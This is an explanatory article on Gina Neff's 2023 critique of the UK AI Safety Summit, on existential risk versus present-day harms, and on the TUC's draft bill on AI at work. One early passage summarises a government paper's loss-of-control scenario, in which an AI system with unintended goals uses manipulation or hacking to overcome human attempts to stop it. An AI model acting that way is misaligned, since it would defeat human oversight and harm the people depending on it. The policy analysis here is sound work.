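# Gina Neff on existential risk and the present-day harms of AI

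## Who is Gina Neff, and what dispute did she enter in 2023?

Gina Neff is a sociologist who studies how new technologies change workplaces and everyday life. She runs the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at the University of Cambridge and is Professor of Responsible AI at Queen Mary University of London. In 2023 the British government was preparing the AI Safety Summit, an intergovernmental meeting on the most advanced AI models, while well-known researchers and company heads warned that AI might one day wipe out humanity. Neff welcomed the summit, but argued that talk of extinction should not hide what AI was already doing to workers, citizens and the economy. Her remarks were part of a longer dispute over whether to worry mainly about the AI systems now in use or about far more capable systems to come.

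### A sociologist of work

Neff holds a doctorate in sociology from Columbia University. Her book *Venture Labor* (2012) is about "Silicon Alley", the cluster of internet companies that grew up in New York City in the 1990s. According to the publisher's summary on Penguin Random House's website, the book sets out to explain why employees there behaved like entrepreneurs. They put their own time, energy and other resources into their jobs, an investment Neff calls "venture labor", and preferred the chance to be creative to the stability of a set schedule.

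Neff found some bravado and naïveté in her interviews with dot-com workers. She also found cold calculation, according to the publisher's text reproduced by the bookseller IberLibro. Her broader explanation, given in a Microsoft Research talk titled *How Entrepreneurs Came to Own Innovation*, was that venture labor was part of a long shift of economic risk onto individuals. The chance of a large reward or loss replaced loyalty between firm and employee. This gave companies more flexibility but left their staff less secure, and the boom made the bargain look glamorous.

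In *How Venture Labor Sheds Light on the Digital Platform Economy*, Antonio Casilli (2017) extended the argument beyond well-paid web designers to the deskilled and badly paid tasks that people do for online platforms. He argues that these workers, too, come to see the work as serving their own private goals, while the value they produce collects at the centre.

*Venture Labor* asks who bears the losses when a firm's gamble on something new fails. The book is not about AI, but the question applies there too. One example is algorithmic management, the use of software to hire, schedule, monitor, assess, discipline or dismiss workers. The employer who buys such software gets cheaper and faster decisions, but a worker it wrongly marks as a poor performer loses shifts or the job. Neff's later insistence on asking who bears the losses from AI is much easier to follow with the earlier book in mind.

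By 2022 she was executive director of the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, which studies how to hold powerful technology companies and systems to democratic account. Its *Annual report 2021-2022* (2022) names work in a digitised world as one of its main research themes, so her interest in AI and jobs was well established before the summit. She spoke in 2023 as head of the centre. Her chair at Queen Mary came later. A job advertisement from Queen Mary University of London (2024) described her laboratory there as newly established in December 2024.

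She held both posts in 2026. She was also Deputy Chief Executive Officer of Responsible AI UK, a £33 million national research programme, and sat on the board of the Institute for the Future of Work, according to the Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership's *Professor Gina Neff*. The Cambridge institute, which works with businesses, took in the Minderoo Centre in July 2026. The institute's *Bringing responsible AI and business leadership together* (2026) announced the move and a new gift of £3 million over three years from the Minderoo Foundation.

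### The terms of the dispute

Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The standard example is loss of control. In *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the summit, UK Government officials described two ways this might happen. People might hand more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems are cheaper or work better, until the economy depends on them so heavily that taking the decisions back becomes too costly. Alternatively, a system might act to reduce human control. It would need a disposition to do so, which could come from a malicious user's instructions or from a goal its developers never intended. It would also need enough skill, for instance at manipulating people or breaking into computers, to overcome human efforts to stop it. The officials judged in October 2023 that existing systems lacked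 that skill, and they noted that experts disagreed sharply about whether later systems would have it.

AI safety is the research and policy tradition concerned mainly with severe harm of this kind from highly capable AI. AI ethics is the research and advocacy tradition concerned mainly with fairness, accountability, rights and power in AI now in use. It addresses present-day harms, meaning the damage these systems already do, such as discrimination, surveillance, unfair dismissal and abusive imagery.

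One example is the 2023 audit of police use of facial recognition by Neff and Evani Radiya-Dixit, listed on Queen Mary University of London's *Professor Gina Neff* page. Face-matching software can do harm without being very advanced. Officers may stop the wrong person, the mistakes may affect some groups more often than others, and the person stopped may never find out why. Such faults can also be hard to fix. The UK Government's discussion paper explained that deleting race and gender from a model's training data has mostly failed to cure bias, because the model can infer them from names and locations.

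The two traditions overlap more than their quarrels suggest. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the official introduction to the meeting, defined AI safety as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, including psychological and economic harm to individuals as well as physical harm to nations. That definition would cover a wrongful dismissal by software. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and the discussion paper also observed that a discriminatory model is a kind of alignment failure, since it behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Most of the disagreement is therefore about priorities and who gets to set them.

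The distraction argument is that attention to existential risk reduces the attention or resources given to present-day harms. It differs from scepticism about the risk itself. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, a New York Times article, reported that some sceptics thought AI too immature to threaten human existence and worried more about biased and incorrect answers. Those sceptics were judging what AI can do, whereas the distraction argument is about how politicians, funders and journalists divide their time and money. It could be true even if the danger of extinction were real, and someone who thinks extinction wildly improbable could still see no evidence that discussing it has kept anyone else from being heard.

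The remaining term, frontier AI, is a policy term from 2023. The government used it for general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and named the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as the main examples. Four AI companies had defined it more narrowly when they launched an industry body that July, requiring a frontier model to exceed existing models' capabilities, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, called the term "undefinable" and a moving target, and objected that it kept existing models away from regulation.

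The words "match or exceed" partly address Strait's complaint, because they cover the leading chatbots already on sale. They don't cover a shift-scheduling program or a police face-matching system, since neither is a general-purpose model, and that is a large omission for someone with Neff's interests.

### From open letters to a summit

The risk that AI could cause human extinction became a subject for British ministers within about ten weeks in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), has since gathered 31,810 signatures.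 Few people at the leading laboratories signed it, but Elon Musk did, as did Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI whose research institute, Mila, confirmed his support in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023).

The letter combined concerns about information and work with fears about superintelligence. Its signatories asked whether machines should flood the public with propaganda and whether people should automate away all the jobs, build minds that might replace them, and risk losing control of civilisation. The remedies included dedicated regulators, independent audits and legal liability for harm that AI causes, which could help a worker with a grievance against an algorithm as well as anyone afraid of superintelligence. The pause itself, though, would not have reduced present-day harms. The organisers stressed in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about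 FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that they were not asking for a ban on systems already on the market.

On 30 May a different nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, released a 22-word statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and listed that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by the time Roose wrote about it. They included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the three researchers who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and the heads of the three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The third winner, Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, had not signed.

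Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that he had kept the text short because a menu of thirty proposals would have diluted the message. The brevity certainly helped to collect signatures, and it let company heads sign without agreeing to do anything in particular, whereas the March letter would have obliged them to stop training their next models. The 22-word statement does not mention present-day harms, and newspapers understandably led with extinction. But in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisers wrote that it was crucial to address the damage people were already feeling, and Hendrycks listed misinformation among the immediate risks.

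Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, had met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May, six days before the statement. They discussed subjects from disinformation and national security to "existential threats", according to the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). After the statement came out, he told broadcasters he wanted people to feel reassured because the government was "looking very carefully at this", according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*.

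On 7 June he announced that Britain would host the first major global summit on AI safety. The UK Government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, referred directly to the previous week's warning. It also carried approving comments from five technology executives, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Palantir, Microsoft and the British AI firm Faculty. It quoted no trade unionists, civil-society groups or university researchers.

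Even so, Sunak also talked about other risks. When asked at London Tech Week that month whether he believed in an existential risk, he began with the effect on jobs and the danger of misuse before turning to the risks that "some would call existential". The Independent reported the exchange in *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*.

### The agenda and the speech of 26 October

According to the June announcement, the meeting would discuss "the risks of AI, including frontier systems". By the autumn the organisers had narrowed the plan. Around 100 participants would meet at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, on 1 and 2 November, and would concentrate on misuse, such as using AI to help with a biological or cyber attack, and on loss of control. Besides frontier models, the organisers allowed for a few specialised systems with dangerous capabilities.

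The UK Government openly acknowledged that it had left out misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation. It called these wider risks, denied that it meant to minimise them, and said that other forums could deal with them better. These included the OECD and the Council of Europe abroad, and the government's own white paper on AI regulation at home. This division of labour is reasonable, provided that the other forums do their share, but it meant that the prime minister's personal attention and most of the media coverage went to the risks the government had chosen to focus on.

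In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given at the Royal Society on 26 October, Sunak (2023) first warned that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build, then moved to terrorism, fraud and child sexual abuse. Loss of control came last, as something that might happen "in the most unlikely but extreme cases". He quoted the May statement in full, then said that this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over" and that some experts thought it would never happen at all. He wanted to act anyway because the consequences would be so serious and because the people building the technology were themselves giving the warning.

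He announced an AI Safety Institute, a government body that would test new kinds of AI. Its work would cover everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, which on paper gave it a broader remit than the summit. Queen Mary University of London later advertised for a researcher to join Neff's group on a project about monitoring and reducing AI risks in workplaces. The money came from a research programme tied to the institute, which is a small sign that the remit was broad in practice too.

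Sunak was much less forthcoming about legislation. He said Britain would not "rush to regulate" and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. That question is fair for a model that nobody has built, but weaker for hiring software that employers have used for years. He mentioned jobs in the speech only as something AI would create or attract, and did not repeat the worry about employment he had voiced in June. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported experts' complaint that the government was still giving too much weight to speculative catastrophes and too little to harm already under way. Neff had a similar complaint. By then she was working with the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British trade unions, on legal protection for people managed by software.

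## What did Neff say about existential risk?

Neff made her most direct remark on existential risk to the Guardian in early September 2023: "We can't let existential risks blind us to the challenges we face today." She was about to begin work on a TUC taskforce that would draft a law on AI and workers' rights. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy announced that she would co-chair it with Kate Bell, the TUC's assistant general secretary, and HR Grapevine's *TUC launches taskforce to safeguard workers from AI* (2023) reported the news on 4 September. Ministers published five objectives for the AI Safety Summit on the same day, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Three of them named frontier AI, and none mentioned work.

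In that sentence, Neff was warning about attention. She did not say that existential risks were imaginary or small, or that the blinding had already happened. She said a good deal more in the ten days around the summit, much of it about what the meeting would leave out.

### The Royal Society panel

On 25 October Neff took part in an official pre-summit event at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, on the risks AI might pose across the sciences. She sat with Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI. The UK Government had promised that the results of such events would feed directly into its planning, so she was something of an insider when she criticised the summit's agenda that evening, on a panel at the same institution.

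Neff worried that companies could use AI to build new monopolies over infrastructure that other businesses cannot do without, Computer Weekly reported. If a few firms owned the only AI systems good enough to run a modern business on, they could set the terms for everyone else and keep much of the gain. "Those are questions that aren't on the table at the summit," she said. She thought these questions were also why the public was so interested in AI.

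This worry doesn't fit neatly on either side of the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety. A person can share it without believing in superintelligence, but it also applies to systems built after 2023, because a monopoly over AI becomes more valuable as the AI improves.

Ben Brooks, head of policy at the generative AI company Stability AI, was more critical on the same panel. He complained that the emphasis on frontier models narrowed the discussion to "a small basket of speculative risks" and away from everyday ones. Computer Weekly's reporter summarized the whole panel as saying that talk of existential risk had drawn focus away from harm already happening. Neff's quoted remarks are narrower than that summary, because she was describing the contents of one meeting.

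### The summit diary

Neff's *AI Safety Summit Diary* (2023) records her meetings, panels and interviews in seven entries from 25 October to 3 November. In the first entry, she wrote that AI safety "isn't just a challenge for the future" and "isn't just a technical problem", since employers and workers were already facing it. The word "just" in both phrases leaves room for future dangers and for technical work on them.

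After Sunak spoke on 26 October, Neff wrote that it had been "great" to hear from him and that the threats from the most advanced systems were "not fully understood". She added that the summit would create a framework for discussing them. She thought Britain needed better skills and literacy for people working with AI, more capacity for existing regulators, and legislation to deal with the new problems. She wrote that these were "not the kinds of policies that are on the table", but that they were the ones people cared about.

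Neff offered no survey to support her claim about public opinion. The claim is plausible, and participants in the UK Government's pre-summit events reported public concern that AI could affect jobs even when companies deployed it safely. But people can worry about a catastrophe as well as their jobs.

On 30 October she attended the first day of the AI Fringe, a public programme of events held in London around the summit, at the British Library. She came away thinking about what is lost when organisers close access to such conversations. Linda Bonyo, founder of the Lawyers Hub, had described her own journey to get into the UK and asked about the other 10,000 African lawyers who could not get a visa. Neff also applied her complaint about narrow agendas to her own field, not only to people worried about extinction. She wrote that conversations about responsible AI risked ignoring the concerns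 of regional economies.

Neff had spent the previous week saying what the summit lacked, but the next day she made her warmest comments about it. Asked by the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation whether it was a good starting point, she said it helped to bring research together and do "important horizon scanning" of safety concerns at an international level. She agreed with Sunak that no country could manage alone, and wanted all the leading AI powers involved. She also praised a new doctoral training centre in AI safety, led from the University of York, as "brilliant and timely". She was pleased that the social scientists Genevieve Bell and Alondra Nelson would be at Bletchley Park, where she expected them to be good representatives of sociotechnical approaches, which study a technology together with the people and institutions that use it.

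On 2 November, after a panel on the future of work, Neff wrote that without meaningful regulation the risks of frontier models would be "a burden on 'us'". She may have been paraphrasing a fellow panellist, who had said that people and companies were asking whether all of this was up to them. Either way, she treated those risks as a reason to regulate, which suggests she did not regard frontier AI as a diversion. That evening she had dinner with AI policy specialists, including Google DeepMind's head of policy, and they agreed that the summit and the Fringe had shown how much work remained. In the last entry, Neff reported on a UK-India workshop and argued for policies that match across borders, because AI "knows no national boundaries".

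### On the radio

The summit brought Neff, a critic of its agenda, a lot of airtime. On the day of Sunak's speech, the BBC's six o'clock television news and its Radio 4 bulletins used an interview with her, and she discussed the summit on Times Radio. That evening she joined the mathematician Hannah Fry on a podcast to talk about the risks and opportunities of AI (Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, *BBC Newscast*, 2023). Swedish public television interviewed her the following week.

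On 1 November, as delegates gathered at Bletchley Park, Neff appeared on Radio 4's *Woman's Hour* with Emma Hardy of the Internet Watch Foundation, which works against child sexual abuse imagery online. They discussed how AI was already increasing the amount of this imagery. Neff described a "democratisation of harms", in which many more people could get the tools to hurt others. She also asked what AI safety would look like through a feminist lens, and drew on community workshops, connected with her former student Julia Slupska, in which participants defined their own cybersecurity threats. This method lets the people at risk define safety, but the British government had chosen the summit's risks in advance, though it consulted widely about them.

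Later that day Andrew Marr interviewed her on LBC, a talk radio station, straight after speaking to Paul Scully, the minister for tech and the digital economy. By her own account, she told Marr that the summit left out the concerns most people care about, from building digital skills to working with powerful AI tools. For most people, she said, what needed examining was "the here and now: our information, jobs and communities". Marr replied that she had given him a "prickle of optimism" about how AI and its regulation might turn out.

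### Which claims were hers

Critics of the summit that autumn commonly combined several claims that don't depend on one another. Some said the agenda omitted what most people care about. Others said attention to extinction can hide present-day harms, that extinction scenarios are speculative, or that technology leaders promote them out of self-interest.

Neff clearly made the claim about the agenda, repeating it on the panel, in the diary and on LBC within about a week. The items she said were missing varied, and included monopoly, skills and the capacity of regulators.

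In the Guardian, she also warned, but only warned, that attention to extinction can hide other problems. To show that it does, one would need evidence that it displaces attention to those problems, and the omission of a subject from one summit is not enough. Without the fear of extinction, Sunak might have held a summit on algorithmic management, or he might have held no summit. Neff's complaints about the agenda suggest that she thought some displacement was happening, but she did not try to measure it.

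Brooks and Computer Weekly's reporter used the word "speculative". The closest Neff came to it was putting "existential threat" in quotation marks in her diary, when listing risks that had caught the public's attention. She may have been signalling doubt, or just quoting a phrase that was widely used that month. She also praised the "smartness" of Sir Nigel Shadbolt, who told an audience at the Fringe that "there is nothing at home in the circuits" of frontier models and that they would not become conscious. But a system can be dangerous without being conscious, and the loss-of-control scenarios in the government's discussion paper do not depend on consciousness.

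Neff warned that a few firms might dictate the terms of the economy. This concern is about what powerful companies could do, whatever their leaders believe about extinction. In her panel remarks and diary, she did not accuse company heads of talking up extinction for their own benefit.

Neff and her allies used similar language, so their words are easy to confuse. Mary Towers of the TUC wrote in a blog series for the Royal Academy of Engineering that she wanted to look at AI's effect on workers "in the here and now", the same phrase Neff used on LBC. Towers then described "potentially existential" risks to the ways people relate to each other, learn and work, which stretches the term well beyond extinction. Neff seems to have kept to the ordinary meaning, since her sentence in the Guardian only makes sense if existential risks are different from the challenges of today.

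### What the summit discussed

The UK Government published the programme on 16 October, nine days before Neff's panel. It scheduled eight roundtables for the first day. Four were about risks: misuse, unpredictable jumps in capability, loss of control, and the integration of frontier AI into society. The last of these covered election disruption, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality. The other four were about what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do. The day ended with a panel on AI in education. On the second day, Sunak was to meet a small group of governments, companies and experts while ministers agreed next steps.

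The programme therefore covered bias and the abuse imagery that Neff discussed on *Woman's Hour*, but alongside many other topics. Work, adult skills and market power had no session of their own. Her description of the published agenda was accurate on these points.

The conversation at Bletchley was broader than the programme. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries agreed with the roundtable chairs, the group on society called for clearer application of existing rules on privacy, liability and intellectual property. It also wanted governments to give citizens a say in how they use AI. Marietje Schaake of Stanford University chaired that group, whose summary described frontier AI's risks to society as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". Participants in the group on national policy wanted education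 and skills to help close the digital divide. The scientists' group warned against the concentration of power already seen on the internet.

The group on loss of control, led by Singapore's minister Josephine Teo, was more cautious than the newspaper headlines about extinction. Its members concluded that current models posed no existential risk, and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that could substantially escape human control. But they could not rule out an existential threat from later models, and suggested that restrictions on some parts of frontier development, or even a pause, might be suitable.

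In one sentence near the end, the UK government's closing summary also records a discussion of market concentration and "the potential challenges of monopolisation", a subject Neff had said was excluded. It also reports a range of views on skills and many calls to treat current harms as urgently as those at the frontier.

In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union called fairness, accountability, bias mitigation and privacy "critically important", but looked mainly to existing international bodies to deal with them. Together, they planned instead to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and develop policies in response. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but did not mention extinction.

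| Subject | Published programme | Discussion at the summit | Bletchley Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | One roundtable | Yes | Central to the joint agenda |
| Bias and discrimination | Part of one roundtable | Yes | Called important, left mainly to existing bodies |
| Skills for using AI | No session, though one panel on education | Yes | Absent |
| Market concentration | No session | Yes, briefly | Absent |
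| Algorithmic management | No session | None recorded | Absent; "employment" appears in a list of areas where AI is in use |

The practical results followed the same priorities. Governments and companies agreed on a plan to test new models before release, and countries backed a scientific report on frontier AI led by Yoshua Bengio. An £80 million collaboration on AI for development, mainly in Africa, did reach beyond frontier risk, but nobody announced anything on competition or the management of workers. Neff was right if "on the table" means open for decision, but if it means open for discussion, she was right about the programme and partly wrong about the event.

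The guest list helps explain the gap. The UK Government named 46 academic and civil-society organisations, including the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Ada Lovelace Institute, all closely associated with AI ethics. It also named Responsible AI UK, the research programme whose strategy group Neff led, though according to her diary she was in London and Cambridge on the two days of the summit. The Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, which had organised that year's public warnings, were also on the list. Industry had 40 places. Half went to organisations headquartered in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

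No trade union appeared on the list. Andrew Pakes, deputy general secretary of the Prospect union, objected to this before the summit, pointing out that AI was already spreading through workplaces. Computer Weekly reported that more than 100 unions and civil-society groups called the meeting a "missed opportunity" in an open letter, partly because it excluded workers. Neff's complaint is strongest where it concerns work, because Bletchley included several participants from the AI ethics tradition but none from organised labour.

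### After 2023

Neff has made no known later statement on existential risk, so it is hard to say whether her view has changed. *Prof Gina Neff*, a Bennett School of Public Policy profile from her time at Cambridge, describes her research on workers, workplaces and everyday life much as she did in the diary.

In 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* reported that the institute would no longer consider bias or freedom of expression. This decision narrowed the work of a permanent public body, whereas Neff's complaint in 2023 was about a two-day meeting.

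## What did Neff want done about present-day harms?

Neff put most of her practical effort into employment law. The TUC taskforce drafted a complete bill on algorithmic management within eight months. Her centre also audited police facial recognition, and she put her name to advice on how Britain should use generative AI.

### How software can cost someone a job

Suppose a company installs software that logs the keystrokes of its customer-service staff. The UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026), a consultation paper on monitoring at work, gives a similar example. Over several weeks the software records how much each employee types, calculates a productivity score from it, and alerts a manager when a score drops too low. The manager doesn't know how the score is calculated, but he has a large team and the number looks objective. He gives one employee a formal warning and, after another month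 of low scores, dismisses her for poor performance.

Suppose also that she has arthritis and dictates most of her messages. She helps as many customers as her colleagues do, but the surveillance software records very little typing and gives her a misleading score. The same bias would affect other disabled staff who avoid the keyboard. She could easily explain the error if she knew that the company was counting keystrokes, but her dismissal letter mentions only performance. If she complains, the manager can point to the score and the supplier can reply that the manager made the decision, so neither has to account for the error.

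British law already offers her some help. Under data protection law, people can demand information and human intervention when an organisation makes a significant decision about them by purely automated means. According to the UK government, a decision still counts as purely automated if a manager only gives it a token signature. But if the manager sincerely studies the score and believes it, the decision probably no longer counts, and those safeguards don't apply. She could still claim unfair dismissal or disability discrimination, but only if she suspects that something went wrong.

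Nobody knows how common such cases are. The consultation paper cites a 2025 survey in which one in three organisations actively monitored employees' digital activity, but other estimates of workplace monitoring range from 20% to 85%, depending partly on what the researchers counted. In one court case, described in the BBC's *TUC: Government failing to protect workers from AI*, judges ordered two ride-hailing firms to hand over information about automated decisions to dismiss workers in Britain and Portugal.

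Software can also cut workers' income even when they keep their jobs. The TUC's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), a submission to a parliamentary committee, cites Oxford research on Uber drivers. After Uber introduced algorithmic pricing in 2023, the drivers' hourly income before costs fell from over £22 to just over £19, while Uber's commission rose from roughly 25% to 29%.

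### The taskforce and its bill

The TUC led the taskforce, and the committee that Neff and Bell chaired advised it. According to the TUC, the committee's members included the industry body techUK, the professional body for human resources managers, the Ada Lovelace Institute, several unions and four MPs, among them the Conservative David Davis. The employment lawyers Robin Allen and Dee Masters wrote the bill, and the TUC published it on 18 April 2024.

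It is hard to tell how much of the bill was Neff's, and no particular clause can safely be called hers. The TUC stated that the policy in it was its own and should not be attributed to the committee's members, and it credited her centre with helping to administer the project. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Draft law calls for protections at work when employers use AI* (2024) went further and called the bill a co-production. Neff clearly supported the bill's aim, having said at the launch that laws must "ensure that AI works for all".

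The *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill*, drafted by Allen and Masters (2024), would bind employers in Great Britain, including prospective employers, and anyone acting on their behalf. Most duties would begin when an employer uses AI for "high-risk" decisions, meaning those that could affect a person's legal rights or have a similarly significant effect. These duties would apply even if the software only supported the decision. This would close the gap in data protection law, because a dismissal would be covered even if the manager sincerely believed the keystroke score.

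The rights depend on a person's legal status. In British law, an "employee" has a contract of employment, while "worker" is a wider category that includes many people in the gig economy.

| Provision | Who benefits | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before use, repeated at least every 12 months | Employees, workers and jobseekers | High-risk decisions only |
| Consultation at least a month before use, repeated every 12 months | Employees and workers | No veto |
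| Register of AI systems in use | Employees, workers and jobseekers | Only as far as reasonably practicable |
| Written personal explanation, normally within 28 days | Employees, workers and jobseekers | The person must ask, normally within three months |
| Reconsideration by a trained human who can change the decision | Employees, workers and jobseekers | The person must ask, normally within six months |
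| Protection against dismissal through unfair reliance on AI | Employees | The employer can show that its reliance was fair |
| Right to ignore work messages outside working hours | Employees | Emergencies and collective agreements |

In the keystroke case, the employer would have had to describe the software's logic, its data and its risks to equality before using it, then share and discuss that assessment with staff. Someone might well have mentioned dictation then. This requirement is the most useful part of the bill because it could expose a bad measure before anyone lost a job over it. Later assessments would have to record how often human reviewers had changed the software's decisions, which would give the employer a rough idea of how often the software was wrong.

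The bill would also make discrimination easier to prove by requiring an employer accused of discriminating through AI to show that it had not. The employer would have a defence if it had neither built nor modified the system, had audited it for discrimination at every stage of its development, and had put safeguards in place. Neff's centre presented this defence as evidence that employers could still use AI. But the audit would have to cover the collection of training data, which a firm buying ready-made software may have no way to inspect.

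The centre's summary reported an outright workplace ban on emotion recognition software, which infers people's feelings from their faces or voices. But Allen and Masters's text prohibited its use only in high-risk decisions that might harm the person concerned.

Individuals would enforce most of these rights in an employment tribunal, where each side normally pays its own costs. The employer would have to prove that it had complied. Tribunals could award compensation and recommend changes, although the draft left the maximum sums blank. Unions could also obtain anonymised data about their members, which would help them find patterns that no single worker could see. Much of the enforcement would still depend on whether people who had just lost their jobs were willing to bring a claim.

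The definition of AI also has a gap. It covers systems that infer from their input how to produce an output, so it might not cover a program that only counts keystrokes and applies a fixed cut-off, even though the harm to the employee would be the same.

### What became of the bill

The bill has not become law. Linklaters' *What might AI regulation in the UK workplace look like?* noted that it had no government backing when it appeared. Labour, which won the general election that July, had made a narrower promise that employers who wanted to introduce surveillance technology would have to consult and negotiate with unions or elected staff representatives.

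The Employment Rights Act 2025, which received royal assent that December, strengthened collective bargaining but did not include the bill's rules on AI. It also left out the promised measure on surveillance. Osborne Clarke's *Workplace surveillance technologies*, a law firm's guide to the reforms, lists that measure as "Not part of the ERA".

Ministers finally opened a consultation on 8 July 2026. They offered three options: a statutory code of practice, a legal duty to consult and negotiate, or guidance without legal force. They added that doing nothing was still possible. The consultation improves on the 2024 bill by covering monitoring software whether or not it uses AI.

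The code would do little for the employee in the keystroke case. She would first have to win a claim for unfair dismissal or discrimination, and the tribunal could then adjust her compensation by up to 25% if the company had unreasonably ignored the code. Many gig workers could not bring a claim for unfair dismissal. The duty to consult would apply earlier, though the UK government has left open whether it would cover workers as well as employees.

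In its July 2026 submission, the TUC asked the government to legislate for the provisions of the 2024 bill, including risk assessments, human oversight of high-risk decisions and stronger data rights. It also wanted statutory collective bargaining to cover new technology, more money for the bodies that enforce equality and safety law, and workers to elect a third of the board at companies with more than 250 employees. The last demand goes well beyond anything Neff is known to have proposed. Closer to her worry about monopoly, the TUC wanted the competition regulator to challenge dominant firms that impose terms on creative workers.

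The consultation closed on 30 September. Hodge (2026), in *UK considers future of using workplace monitoring tools*, still described the rules as under consideration on 3 December, more than two and a half years after the TUC published its bill.

### Objections to legislating early

In 2024 the Conservative government accepted that AI would eventually need legislation, but only "once understanding of risk has matured", according to Taylor Wessing's *Law AI and the workplace* (2024). In the meantime it relied on existing regulators, such as those for data protection, finance and competition, to write rules for their own fields. CMS's *Is the UK's pro-innovation approach to AI regulation sustainable?* noted that the United States had taken a similar approach, while the European Union had passed a general law.

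The TUC's bill regulates the employer's decision, so it mostly doesn't have to anticipate what future models can do. If it did, waiting to legislate would make sense. A dismissed employee needs an explanation however capable the software behind the decision is. Ministers would also have to review the bill's definitions at least every two years. The drawback of this flexibility is that Parliament would leave a great deal for ministers to decide later, including what counts as "reasonably practicable".

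The Labour government's objections in 2026 were more practical. Employers often introduce monitoring through pilots and updates, so it may be unclear when a duty to consult begins. A broad definition could require firms to consult over trivial changes, while a narrow one could tempt them to stay just outside it. Small businesses may have no human resources department, and long negotiations could discourage employers from adopting useful technology.

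The bill partly addresses these objections. Its yearly reassessments suit software that keeps changing, and ministers could relax the main duties for employers with fewer than ten employees. But a firm with fifteen would get no relief, and the bill leaves to later guidance how assessments should deal with modified software. The objection about updates is the hardest to meet, and a workable law would probably need a clear test for which changes matter.

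Supporters also argue that unchecked monitoring is expensive for employers. In *CWU response to government consultation on workplace monitoring technologies* (2026), the Eastern No5 Branch of the communication workers' union blamed it for stress, sickness absence and poor staff retention. The government accepts part of this, since its own paper links excessive monitoring with lower motivation and higher turnover. Even sensible employers may need some forcing, because they may not connect a resignation in March with software they bought in January. A duty to listen to staff could help them notice the connection.

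The government says employers do not always understand Britain's existing laws or apply them consistently. That supports better guidance as much as a new statute, but guidance can't create a right that doesn't exist. *Negotiating the future of work*, from the centre-left think tank IPPR, concluded that British law gives workers little scope to influence whether and how their employers adopt surveillance.

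In a YouGov poll from April 2024, cited by the TUC (2024), 69% of working adults agreed that employers should have to consult staff before introducing technologies such as AI. This gives some support to Neff's claim in her summit diary about what the public cared about, though respondents did not have to weigh consultation against action on frontier AI.

### The facial recognition audit

Neff's centre had already tried another way of dealing with present-day harms, by writing a standard and checking powerful institutions against it. Evani Radiya-Dixit, a visiting fellow, spent a year developing an audit of police facial recognition in England and Wales. The centre published it in October 2022, and Neff spoke at the launch.

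Radiya-Dixit drew up minimum ethical and legal standards, turned them into a scorecard for outsiders to use, and applied it to three police deployments. Biometric Update's *Minimum ethical and legal standards urged for UK facial recognition* lists them as South Wales Police's trials of 2017 to 2019, the Metropolitan Police's live trial of 2016 to 2019, and a South Wales trial of facial recognition on officers' phones in 2021 and 2022. The audit looked beyond the software's accuracy to privacy, equality, accountability and oversight.

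The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *A Sociotechnical Audit* (2022) reported that all three deployments failed. ITPro's *UK police fails ethical tests with "unlawful" facial recognition deployments* gave some of the reasons. People harmed by the technology had no robust means of redress, and police had not properly consulted the public or published enough data for independent scrutiny. A person wrongly stopped in the street would therefore have much the same difficulty as the employee with the keystroke score.

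The centre itself proposed the standards that the police failed, so the result depends on whether one accepts them. The standards were not unusual, though, since the Court of Appeal separately ruled the earlier South Wales trials unlawful. Three trials, the last of which ended in 2022, also can't show how well police use the technology today.

The Home Office has since announced plans for a statutory framework in this area and an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards, in *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), published on 4 November. Ministers had consulted widely, so the audit deserves at most a small share of the credit. The framework is also meant to help police adopt new surveillance technology, an aim the audit's supporters may not share.

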